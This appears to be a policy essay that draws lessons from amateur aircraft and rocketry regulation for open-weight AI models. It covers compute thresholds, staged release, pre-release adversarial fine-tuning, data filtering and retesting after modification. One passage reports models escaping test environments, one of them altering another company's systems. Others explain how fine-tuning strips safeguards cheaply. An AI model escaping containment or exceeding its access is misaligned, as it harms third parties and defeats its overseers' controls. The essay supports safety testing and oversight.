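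The same rule moved some heavier model rockets into Class 1. The NAR had used computer simulations to show that, with the same amount of propellant, heavier models fly lower and more slowly. The FAA found that heavier models could do more damage on the ground, but it did not find that they endangered aircraft. It left ground hazards to local law. The threshold therefore reflects the FAA's responsibility for air traffic as well as the total danger.

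Total impulse is also an imperfect guide to altitude, because a slim, light rocket climbs higher than a fat one on the same motor. Tripoli has therefore added its own altitude threshold. According to its *Class 3 Flight Review Committee*, it reviews any rocket that members expect to exceed 100,000 feet at a Tripoli launch, whatever the impulse.

### Crowding the line

People change what they build to stay below a threshold, sometimes in ways that make it less safe. Before the 2008 rule, an amateur rocket's motor had to burn for less than 15 seconds, but some liquid-fuelled rockets work best with a longer burn. Their builders could pay up to $100,000 for the analyses needed for a launch licence or adjust the motor to burn faster. The FAA acknowledged that the adjustment reduced either performance or safety, and removed the limit.

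Ultralight pilots created a larger problem by exceeding the limits that define an ultralight. Ultralights may have only one seat, which leaves no room for an instructor, so the FAA gave several associations exemptions to train people in two-seaters. Owners also flew unregistered machines that were too heavy or too fast to be ultralights. The FAA's *Certification of Aircraft and Airmen for the Operation of Light-Sport Aircraft* (2004) calls these "ultralight-like aircraft" and estimates that 15,000 people operating them would now need pilot certificates.

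The FAA used the light-sport rule to create a legal category for existing aircraft that didn't qualify as ultralights, rather than trying to ground them all. Owners had until 31 January 2008 to register these aircraft, have them inspected and receive experimental certificates. The ultralight training exemptions expired on the same date.

Even then, people argued over the new weight limit. The FAA's 2002 proposal of the same title would have set it at 1,232 pounds and drew 489 comments about weight alone. The final rule allowed 1,320 pounds. The FAA said that "a line must be drawn", but admitted that one could make a case for a somewhat higher or lower figure.

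When many people are just over a threshold, they may be ignoring a sensible rule, or the next set of duties may be too demanding for what they are doing. The ultralight owners had little reason to come forward until the FAA offered them an option between no certificate and the full certification process.

### Britain's single-seat microlights

The United Kingdom has gone further for people who fly alone. Microlights are its lightest class of powered aeroplane. In 2007 the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) stopped requiring airworthiness approval for single-seat microlights that weighed no more than 115 kilograms empty and had a low weight for their wing area. In 2014 it extended the exemption to single-seat microlights generally. Owners became responsible for deciding whether their aircraft were fit to fly. Pilots still need a licence and owners must register the aircraft, so the British rules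 are stricter than the American ultralight rules on both points.

Two-seat microlights stayed under the old system, so comparing them with the exempted aircraft could have provided unusually good evidence about whether airworthiness approval prevents accidents. However, there appears to be no published comparison of accident rates before and after the change. Crash counts alone would not be enough, because the exemption may have encouraged more people to fly. Britain's experience therefore shows that a regulator can withdraw from this part of aviation, but it doesn't establish how withdrawing affects safety.

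### Limits on guidance

A hobby rocket and a small weapon can have the same total impulse. They often differ in guidance, so arms-control rules include thresholds based on what a system can do. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries to restrict exports, applies its strictest controls to unmanned systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. It also covers guidance sets for such missiles that are accurate to within 3.33 percent of the range, or 10 kilometres at a range of 300 kilometres, and airborne satellite-navigation receivers that work at speeds above 600 metres a second.

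US arms-export rules exempt hobby rockets only if they have no active controls. Stanford SSI's *L1 Certification*, a guide from a university space club, notes that these rules take their definition of high-power rocketry from the fire-safety code. It also summarises the NAR's safety code, under which fliers promise not to launch at targets or carry explosive payloads. Many fliers put a satellite tracker in the rocket to find it afterwards, but the same part becomes much more worrying when someone connects it to movable fins.

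In 2003 Bruce Simpson, a New Zealand engineer, set out to build a cruise missile at home for less than US$5,000. He said he wanted to warn governments that terrorists could do the same. He planned to use a simple jet engine and parts that anyone could order, all of which had ordinary uses and were alarming only in combination. He later said that the New Zealand government ended the project by pursuing him over unpaid tax. His announcement and some components don't prove that he could have built a working weapon, but a missile of the kind he described could weigh less than an ultralight, so a limit on size alone would not have singled it out.

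Rules about function are harder to enforce for the same reason. An inspector can weigh a rocket but may have to read its software to learn whether the electronics track the rocket or steer it.

### Thresholds of training compute

AI laws have mostly started with the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Releasing the weights freely doesn't remove these duties. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on other evidence, such as its capabilities and number of users.

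In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have covered fine-tuned versions if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. In 2025, California passed a narrower law that kept the 10²⁶ threshold but mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

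Training compute has advantages as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there are no weights to steal or publish, and without having to settle what counts as dangerous. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations also wouldn't affect amateurs, because a single good graphics card would need about 3,200 years to reach it.

But two models trained with very different amounts of compute can be equally capable. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in July 2024. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total. V3 did better than Llama on most of the tests DeepSeek reported,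 but the EU's presumption covers Llama and not V3.

The number of weights is no more reliable. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others. They consider size no longer a perfect measure of capability or risk, but still a rough guide, since much larger models are often more capable.

### What small models can do now

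When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of the few models thought to be above it. Small models have since beaten GPT-4 on some of the tests where it had stood out. One is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released in 2025. It uses about 3 billion weights for each token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 6.5 × 10²³ operations, a fifteenth of the threshold. It scores higher than the original GPT-4 on mathematics and coding tests, and a compressed version runs on a single good graphics card.

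So a model trained with little computation can now do some of what the threshold was meant to cover. The comparison has limits, because small models store fewer facts, which may matter more in biology than in coding. Alibaba also trained its smaller models partly on the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation, and the calculation for the small model leaves out the computation used to train those larger models.

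Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall in three years by a factor of 2^(36/8), or about 23, so a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in late 2023 would need about 4.4 × 10²³ now. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then cover many more developers, including academic groups.

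A 254-pound aircraft is about as dangerous now as it was when the FAA wrote the ultralight rule in 1982, so the agency could spend two decades collecting evidence before it changed the light-sport limits. But a compute threshold for AI would be useless if nobody revised it for that long.

Some harms come from models that fall below any plausible compute threshold, such as home-made deepfake models. Regulators could address this by setting different thresholds for different uses. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note.

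### Capability thresholds and tiered release

A capability threshold is based on what the finished model can do. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for example, puts a model in its "high" category for biology if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat. Such a threshold tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations does, and it would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold missed.

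It is also much harder to measure. Testers have to decide how much help is "meaningful" and try to draw out the model's full ability. Even the eight-week trial with laboratory novices could not rule out a large effect. A result can go out of date after release if somebody fine-tunes the model or connects it to better tools. The test comes after training, so it can stop a developer from publishing the weights but not from creating them.

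Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers make a model more open only when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. Developers could share a more dangerous model under restrictions instead of choosing between publishing the weights and keeping everything secret. The main obstacle is the lack of a common standard, so one company may decide that a model is too dangerous to publish and a competitor may then release a similar one after hardly any testing.

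OpenAI tried a simple form of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest of four versions in February, looked for signs that the smaller versions were being misused, and published the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. But a developer that finds a problem after publishing the weights can only hold back the next version, whereas the FAA can tighten the conditions on an aircraft that has already flown.

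Rules for open-weight AI could be based on both size and function. Compute could determine which base-model developers must pay for thorough testing, and the results could determine how openly they may release the model. Rules for modifiers need a different trigger, because almost all modifiers are far below any compute threshold and few could afford laboratory testing. These rules could apply to specific changes, such as removing safeguards from a model that tests have shown to be dangerous. Like the ban on active controls in hobby rockets, they would leave most amateurs free to experiment without having to measure anything.

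## Testing before wider use

The FAA doesn't approve the designs of amateur-built aircraft, so nobody can be sure how a new one will behave until it flies. The test period lets the builder find out while few other people are at risk. Some AI developers now do something comparable before they publish weights, either by offering the model through their own servers or by trying to make it dangerous themselves to see whether others could.

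### From the inspection to the logbook entry

Inspecting a parked aircraft may reveal a loose bolt, but not how the aircraft will handle at low speed. Section 91.319(b) of the federal aviation regulations therefore confines the aircraft to an assigned area until test flights show that it is controllable at all its normal speeds and in every manoeuvre it will perform, and that it has no hazardous operating characteristics or design features.

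Under the standard limitation reproduced in EAA's *FAA Releases Policy Memo on Task-Based Phase I*, pilots may make Phase I flights only for testing, and only in daylight and clear weather. They normally fly alone. The FAA's *Amateur-Built Aircraft and Ultralight Flight Testing Handbook* (2023) gives a minimum of 25 hours of flight testing if the FAA has certificated the engine and propeller as a combination, and 40 hours if it has not or if the builder has altered them.

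Until 2026 the FAA also assigned each aircraft a particular test area. Its latest order on airworthiness certification ended automatic assignment, according to EAA's *FAA Issues Order 8130.2M* (2026). Builders may now test over any open water or sparsely populated land with light air traffic, and they must judge for themselves whether an airport is suitable. The FAA can still assign an area if it thinks safety requires one. An earlier version of the order limited test flights to one airport unless the builder could justify a second, but the FAA relaxed that limit in January 2025, General Aviation News reported.

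The handbook suggests testing in stages. Before the first flight, the builder weighs the aircraft to find its centre of gravity, runs the engine, measures the fuel flow and taxis, slowly and then faster. The runway should be at least 4,000 feet long, with emergency landing fields within gliding distance and two experienced people standing by. The pilot spends the first ten hours on fairly gentle flying, such as climbs, descents and checks of the airspeed indicator. Deliberate stalls come between hours 11 and 20, stability tests between hours 21 and 35, and flights at full weight after that. By then the pilot knows the aircraft well enough to have a better chance of recovering if something unexpected happens.

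The builder ends the test period by signing a logbook entry certifying that the aircraft has flown the required hours, meets section 91.319(b) and is safe to operate. The entry also records the stall speed and the best climbing speeds. No inspector comes back to fly the aircraft or read the data.

After a major change, the aircraft must go through at least five more hours of testing. The FAA defines a major change the same way it does for factory-built aircraft. After smaller changes, the owner decides how much testing to do.

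### Nobody checks the results

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2012), a letter to the FAA that followed its study of amateur-built aircraft, criticized this reliance on the builder's word. The logbook entry was the only explicit evidence that an aircraft had met section 91.319(b), and no inspector had to confirm it. No one had to review the builder's test plan beforehand, either. In the EAA's survey, 37 percent of builders called their plan "very detailed", 47 percent "somewhat detailed" and 16 percent "somewhat informal". Investigators of the 2011 accidents found no consistent evidence of whether test plans had existed or how good they were.

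The NTSB concluded that some builders probably weren't testing their aircraft adequately. It had no count of badly tested aircraft and inferred this from the lack of any check. It had more direct evidence on fuel systems. Engines had lost power in their first few hours because of wrongly installed fuel lines, crimped vents, leaks or low fuel pressure, and a ground test could have found these faults.

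The EAA opposed new rules. AVweb's *EAA Responds To NTSB Report* quotes Rod Hightower, then the EAA's president, as saying that "Education, versus new regulation, is a better solution". The FAA promised a working group, but in 2016 it told the NTSB that it lacked the resources to change the rules and would rewrite its handbook instead. The ATSB's *Safety issue* (2016), an Australian file on missing flight manuals, records that the NTSB accepted the handbook rewrite as a possible alternative and kept its two recommendations on test plans and results open until it could review what the FAA had done.

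| What the NTSB asked the FAA to do | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| Require a fuel-system test before certification | Recommended the test in its handbook, and required fuel tests of builders who fly with a second pilot |
| Require builders to submit a test plan for acceptance | Published an optional plan, which builders don't submit |
| Review the results and the flight manual before Phase II | Left the builder to certify completion |
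| Clarify when a second pilot may help | Created a second-pilot programme in 2014 |
| Give guidance on using recorded flight data | Included recorded data in the 2023 handbook |

The NTSB also made four recommendations to the EAA, which had more success with them. The EAA wrote a flight-test manual and, by its own account (EAA, 2018), set up a coalition of 38 organisations to improve training for particular aircraft types. According to the EAA, the NTSB later said the association's work on flight-test training had exceeded the recommendation.

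### A second pilot, or a list of tasks

The usual ban on passengers during the test period also kept out people who could have helped. The NTSB thought a qualified second pilot could make some tests safer, because a pilot alone must both fly and record data. In two of the 2011 test-period accidents, a second person was on board, apparently in breach of the rules.

The FAA's *Additional Pilot Program for Phase I Flight Test* (2014) allows a second pilot on test flights of aircraft built from kits on the FAA's list, if both seats have working controls and the kit maker recommends the engine. The builder must first test the engine and fuel system on the ground, since a second pilot can't prevent a fuel leak. The second pilot must score enough points for recent flying and for experience in similar aircraft. The requirements for the second pilot are strictest at the start, because 65 percent of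 the test-period accidents in 2011 happened within the first eight hours. Once the aircraft and its builder have completed a set of early tests, a less experienced pilot can fill the role.

A second pilot also puts one more person at risk. If every fatal crash killed everyone on board, the second pilot would have to at least halve the chance of a fatal crash to keep expected deaths from rising. The FAA argued from the causes of past accidents that an expert could help, which is plausible but doesn't show how many crashes the programme has prevented.

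Since 2023 builders have also been able to replace the 25 or 40 hours with a list of tasks. The FAA was worried that some pilots "just fly off" the time, circling until they reach the total without learning much about the aircraft. The alternative has 17 flight tests:

- the first flight, the landing gear and flaps, and the airspeed and altitude instruments
- stalls in level flight and in turns
- the best climbing and gliding speeds, range, take-off and landing
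- control in pitch, trim, stability in each axis, and what happens if an electric trim motor runs away

For each test, the builder fills in a card with the aim, the level of risk, the procedure and what counts as success. If the aircraft fails a test, the builder repairs it and tries again, or flies the full hours. The builder must also write an operating handbook and keep it in the aircraft. The EAA argues that this approach gives every flight a purpose and helps later owners, who didn't build the aircraft and need its performance figures (AviationPros, *EAA Advocacy Effort Results in New Option for Task-Based Phase I Flight*, 2023).

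The tasks are a better test than a set number of hours. But the builder needs no approval for the plan and sends nobody the results, so a careless builder can still sign off on work that was never done.

Australia has moved a little further on this point. Its regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, refused to require a flight manual for amateur-built aircraft, partly because people might assume it had checked each manual for accuracy. Since 2018, the Sport Aircraft Association of Australia has instead required its delegates to make sure pilots will get basic operating information, such as speed limits and emergency procedures, before an aircraft receives its Phase 2 certificate. This means someone other than the builder looks at some of what the testing produced. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau still thought owners of older aircraft faced an unnecessary risk.

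### Rockets never leave the test area

Amateur rockets have no test period, because every flight takes place under conditions like those of a first flight. The FAA's authorization for a high-power launch, which fliers usually call a waiver, specifies a place, a time and a maximum altitude. It keeps the rocket and passing aircraft apart for that day only.

Distance protects people on the ground. The 400 newton-second rocket described earlier must stay at least 457 metres from anyone uninvolved. Participants may stand much closer because they know about the launch and are watching it. The NAR's high-power safety code sets their minimum distance at 100 feet (30 metres) for a simple rocket of up to 1,280 newton-seconds, and at 1,500 feet (457 metres) for the largest motors in Class 2. A rocket with several stages or a cluster of motors needs more room, 200 feet (61 metres) for the smaller motors,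 because a motor that fails to light can send the rocket off course.

For rockets, the safety officer's check replaces the test flights. Under the NAR's code, a high-power rocket may weigh no more at launch than a third of its motor's average thrust. The 2.5-kilogram example rocket weighs about 25 newtons, well below the limit of about 67 newtons for its 200 newtons of thrust. The officer also checks that the centre of gravity is far enough ahead of the point where air pressure acts, usually by at least the width of the body tube. Otherwise the rocket may tumble. Fliers must wait if the wind exceeds 20 miles an hour.

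A rocket's good flight last month is weak evidence that today's will go well, because the flier has since fitted a new motor and repacked the parachute. Keeping everyone back for each flight is a small burden, since a flight lasts only minutes. An aircraft, by contrast, would be almost useless to its owner if it could never leave its test area.

### What would have to be true of a model

A test period works in aviation for three reasons. The aircraft tested is the same one that later carries passengers. An early failure harms few people. The aircraft also can't lawfully leave the test area until the builder has signed the logbook.

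Two homebuilt aircraft from the same kit may differ in a fuel line or a wing joint, so each needs its own test. Exact copies of an AI model have the same weights, so one thorough test could cover all of them. But people download open-weight models partly to change them, and they can remove any filter that runs alongside the weights. A test of the released version may therefore not apply to the version that causes harm.

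An open-weight model can be contained only before release, while the developer still holds the only copies. The developer also decides whether to release it, since an American company doesn't need approval from any US authority to publish weights. Someone who then modifies the model at home doesn't need anyone's approval either.

Unlike flight tests, tests of models also have to check whether people could misuse the model to cause harm. A test pilot wants the same things from an aircraft as later pilots will, so its faults tend to show up in ordinary use. A model that answers honest questions perfectly may still help someone attack a hospital's computers, and testers have to act as the attacker would to find that out.

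### Opening access in stages

A developer can let people use a model through a hosted service for some weeks before publishing the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that this lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and strengthen the safeguards, or reconsider the release, while it still controls access. The developer could also let selected users fine-tune the model on its servers, which is closer to what will happen after release. Casper and colleagues argue that malicious users have little reason to disguise their training data if the developer blocks nothing at this stage.

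That argument seems weaker for serious attackers, who could wait for the weights to be released. Hosted access is a good way to learn what ordinary users will do, but it reveals little about attackers who are willing to wait.

Other arrangements keep part of the model from users, though none is yet practical for a leading model. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some layers of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The two must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. If the part on the server is small, attackers can often reconstruct it. Developers could also encrypt a model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods handle models with tens of millions of weights, and the largest open models are at least ten thousand times bigger. Casper and colleagues treat these arrangements as temporary steps towards full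 release.

The test environment for a capable model needs checking as carefully as the model itself, because a model can escape during testing. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, recounts how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment. It then altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after the model became publicly available. According to researchers, the open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it didn't enter anyone else's systems.

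### Attacking the model before release

Since users will alter an open model, its developer can alter it first and test the result. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues estimated how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model by fine-tuning it.

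The researchers trained the model to comply with harmful requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they let the model browse the web and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles in a programming environment. They then compared the altered versions with other open and closed models.

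The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "high" threshold in both fields. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models and did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish the weights, which it did in August 2025.

This test is the closest thing in AI to deliberately stalling an aircraft in a flight test. The researchers trained away the model's safeguards and tested it in the condition people fear, while there was still time to keep it from the public. The results therefore don't depend on the safeguards surviving after release.

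But the company designed the test, ran it and decided what result was acceptable, although it consulted outside experts. Attackers may later find better training methods or connect the model to better tools. The comparison with other open models also has the moving-baseline problem described earlier.

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. There is no standard procedure for these tests, and the results are sensitive to choices such as the training data and the number of training steps. A weak attack would make almost any model look safe, which is a reason for someone other than the developer to run the test, or at least try to repeat it.

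### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers have also tried to build models that are harder to make dangerous, mostly by teaching a model late in training to refuse harmful requests or "unlearn" a subject. These defences have held up badly. Their inventors often report that a model withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers test the same kinds of defence, even the best survive only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The few that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

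The more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues used automatic filters to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on the remaining text. Compared with a model trained on unfiltered text, these models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well on unrelated tests.

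The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biothreat-related text. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the later-stage defences had withstood. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used in training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

That resistance is impressive compared with other defences, but testing it takes little computation. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token, so the attack took about 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A graphics card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about a day and a half. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes on suitable hardware and cost tens of dollars. For a determined group, finding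 good training data could be a bigger obstacle than paying for computation, but nobody has established how big.

A model can also use information that it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the text supplied with the question contained the answer. A model with web access might find such texts itself. It might search badly, as people do in fields they don't know, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

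Results from other groups have been mixed. The gpt-oss study reported that one version of filtering had little effect. Reviewing the research, Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works best when the developer removes a whole area of science or engineering, and less well for a narrow topic or a tendency such as producing abuse. Hacking is particularly hard to filter because attackers and defenders learn from the same text. Filtering can't prevent sexual deepfakes, since the person modifying the model supplies the photographs.

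### Retesting after harmless changes

Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by a large amount. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with no harmful purpose, and compared their responses to 330 harmful requests before and after. The share of harmful responses rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers.

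Those models are old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones. But Casper and colleagues list other changes that can make a model less safe, including merging and compression, which are both common among amateurs.

People who modify a model can't simply reuse the base-model developer's test results. The FAA's rule on major changes to aircraft is a sensible pattern, because it requires a short retest of what may have changed instead of a repeat of the full programme. The FAA can usually tell from the kind of change whether it is major. Someone modifying a model can't reliably do the same, because harmless-looking training data may have a large effect, so every published modified model would need at least a brief check.

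A brief check could take very little work. If fine-tuning had raised a model's rate of harmful responses to 16 percent, a test with 20 randomly chosen harmful requests would produce at least one such response about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.84²⁰). A hobbyist could run that test in minutes if the developer published the requests and a program to score the responses. Detecting smaller changes would take more requests. If the test found a problem, the hobbyist could repair the safeguards or describe the problem on the model card.

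Such a check helps people who want to know how their changes affected a model. Like the logbook entry, it relies on their honesty, and it does not stop anyone from removing the safeguards on purpose. A regulator or model hub could not easily test every model itself. Checking answers to a few questions is quick, but repeating a hostile fine-tuning test on hundreds of new models a day would take a lot of computation.

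### The American review of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites AI developers to have their most capable models tested before release. The main concern is cybersecurity. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, national security agencies will use classified tests to decide which models are covered. Developers who take part give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and the government may share that access with "trusted partners".

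Unlike a test period, the review gives the government no power to withhold permission. The order requires no licence or testing, and developers choose their own release dates. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls the programme voluntary in name only, because the administration could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls or other measures.

MacCarthy wrote in August that the review "apparently excludes" open-weight models, but noted that the administration had disclosed little about the programme. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. They were responding to suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open models, and they stressed how much smaller companies benefit from models they can adapt.

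The usual argument for exempting open models from testing is that users can strip out the safeguards in minutes, so the government would be approving a version that criminals won't use. MacCarthy correctly replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. But this reply understates the difference, because a company can monitor fine-tuning on its own servers, and a model trained on another's answers may be less capable than the original.

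A better reply is that the argument applies only to tests of safeguards. The gpt-oss study measured what a model could do after researchers had removed the safeguards, and government testers could do the same. Two such testers, CAISI and its British counterpart, have already examined an open model at about the right time. They tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer published the weights.

Opponents also doubt that the government could act on a failed test. MacCarthy would ban models that fail, but he quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop legitimate American users while criminals abroad downloaded the weights anyway. MacCarthy answers that US law can reach the hubs and cloud companies most people depend on, and that the United States would need agreements with other countries, above all China, to cover the rest. He adds that exempting open models gives up bargaining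 power, because Chinese developers can then enter the American market without review.

The objection is strong once the weights are public, but much weaker before then, when the developer can still delay or cancel the release. After release, a test result can no longer keep the weights from spreading, so it is odd to review only closed models, which their developers can still withdraw. Even if the present scheme included open models, the developer would still make the decision and could publish despite a bad result.

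## Proof of skill, and clubs that do the overseeing

Test flights can show that an aircraft is sound, but not that its next pilot can handle it, so the FAA licenses pilots separately from aircraft. It relaxes its rules for amateur-built aircraft, but their pilots need the same certificates as pilots of factory-built ones. In high-power rocketry, private clubs check both the fliers and their rockets.

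### What a pilot has to prove

Most Americans who fly for pleasure hold a private pilot certificate. Applicants must be 17 or older and have flown at least 40 hours, some with an instructor and some alone. They take a written test and then fly with an examiner. A sport pilot certificate requires only 20 hours but covers fewer aircraft and allows one passenger. Pilots must normally complete a review with an instructor every two years.

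These certificates cover a whole class of aircraft, such as single-engine land aeroplanes. Someone who learned in an easy-to-fly Cessna can therefore legally switch straight to a fast homebuilt with sensitive controls. An instructor must sign the pilot off for a few features, such as a tailwheel or an engine of more than 200 horsepower, but not for the particular model.

Canada is stricter about the fastest homebuilts. Transport Canada's 2009 *Exemption from Section 549.01 of the Canadian Aviation Regulations* classes an amateur-built aeroplane as high-performance if each square metre of wing carries more than 65 kilograms, or more than 100 kilograms if the wing has flaps. Its pilot needs a rating for that specific type. An 800-kilogram aeroplane with 10 square metres of wing carries 80 kilograms per square metre, so its pilot needs the rating only if it has no flaps. A Lancair IV, a fast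 four-seat kit aircraft, carries more than 150 kilograms per square metre, so its pilot needs the rating with or without flaps. Wing loading is a sensible trigger because a more heavily loaded wing stalls at a higher speed.

Anyone may maintain an amateur-built aircraft in the United States, but once a year a qualified person must inspect it and certify that it is in a safe condition. The primary builder can qualify by getting a repairman certificate, which covers only that aircraft and requires satisfying the FAA that they know how to judge its condition. A later owner usually has to pay a mechanic to do the inspection. The FAA accepts the building work as training for the inspection, which is reasonable when the builder has spent years putting the aircraft together.

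### Learning to fly an unfamiliar aircraft

Transition training prepares a pilot to fly an unfamiliar aircraft. US rules mostly let the pilot decide whether to take it, although an insurer may require it. About a third of kit builders and more than 60 percent of owners of plans-built aircraft had had none, according to Kitplanes' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety Study*, Ron Wanttaja's review of the NTSB's 2012 report. In Australia, the ATSB's *Amateur-built and experimental aircraft* (2009), a survey of owners, found that 70 percent had taken it. Pilots with fewer total hours were more likely to do so.

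That pattern is worrying because pilots who crash amateur-built aircraft tend to have plenty of experience overall but little in the type. The ATSB later compared Australian accident pilots with the owners it had surveyed. The two groups had similar total experience, but the accident pilots had a median of 34 hours in the type, while the owners had a median of 200 hours in any amateur-built aircraft, so the comparison is rough.

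Some pilots skip the training because they can't find a suitable aircraft to train in. Australia's regulator told the ATSB that very few were available. In the United States, the ban on carrying people for hire made the shortage worse. Anyone who wanted to charge for training in their own experimental aircraft needed permission from the FAA, called a letter of deviation authority.

For years, most people assumed that owners could still pay an instructor to teach them in their own aircraft. In 2021, after a court case about paid training in a Second World War fighter, the FAA announced that owners needed a letter too. Owners could get one quickly by email, but they and instructors objected that the paperwork added nothing to safety. Congress removed the requirement for owners in December 2022. A 2024 FAA rule put that change into the regulations and set out when people who offer their aircraft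 for training still need a letter.

The relief for owners does little to help a builder prepare for a first flight. Builders can't train in their own aircraft before it has flown, and they can't normally bring an instructor during the test period. They need to train in somebody else's aircraft of the same or a similar type, so they still depend on the supply of aircraft that people may rent out for training.

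### Rocketry's three levels

Rocketry associations match a flier's certification to the size of the motor. The table gives the levels in NAR's *High Power Rocketry Certifications*.

| Level | Motors | Total impulse of one motor | What the flier must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H and I | 160 to 640 newton-seconds | Build a rocket, answer questions about it and fly it safely |
| 2 | J to L | 640 to 5,120 newton-seconds | Hold Level 1, pass a written exam and make a flight |
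| 3 | M to O | 5,120 to 40,960 newton-seconds | Hold Level 2, log at least three flights at that level, get the design reviewed and make a flight |

The example rocket with 400 newton-seconds of impulse uses an I motor, so its flier needs Level 1. NAR's *HPR Level 1 Procedures* require the candidate, an adult member, to build the rocket personally, from a kit or from scratch, and to use a motor that the associations have approved. Two adult members unrelated to the candidate normally watch the attempt, and at least one must already hold Level 1. They inspect the rocket and ask, for example, where its centre of gravity is and how the candidate worked out that it would be stable.

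The witnesses must see the flight in person, because the NAR doesn't accept video. The rocket has to fly straight, open its parachute and come down safely. The candidate then brings the rocket back for another inspection, and it should be fit to fly again without repair.

NAR's *Level 3 HPR Certification* requires a member of a special committee to approve the plans before construction begins. The candidate photographs anything that later assembly will hide, much as an aircraft builder does. Two independent electronic systems must be able to release each parachute, and the candidate must test the electronics beforehand. Two experienced members inspect the finished rocket and watch the flight. If the rocket lands in a tree and the candidate can't retrieve it, the attempt fails.

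Even so, the NAR warns that one demonstration "does not guarantee consistent safe performance". A careless flier whose rockets come down safely 80 percent of the time would have an 80 percent chance of passing on the first attempt and a 96 percent chance of passing within two. Even ten safe flights in a row would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Because the certificate shows only that a flier has learned the basics, the clubs also inspect certified fliers' rockets, and the safety officer decides whether each one is fit to launch.

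Since 2021, recreational drone flyers in the United States have had to pass a much easier test, the free online Recreational UAS Safety Test. Flyers who answer a question wrong see an explanation and can try again, so almost anyone who finishes will pass. The certificate never expires, and flyers must show it if the FAA or the police ask. The test makes sure that beginners have seen the basic rules, at almost no cost to them or the government, but it does not measure skill because it involves no flying.

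### Clubs that act as regulators

Besides certifying fliers and approving motors, the American rocketry associations help write safety codes that many states adopt as law. The National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, publishes these codes for model and high-power rockets, and representatives of the rocketry associations sit on the committee that drafts them. The high-power code requires fliers to be certified, so a club's decision can determine whether somebody may fly legally.

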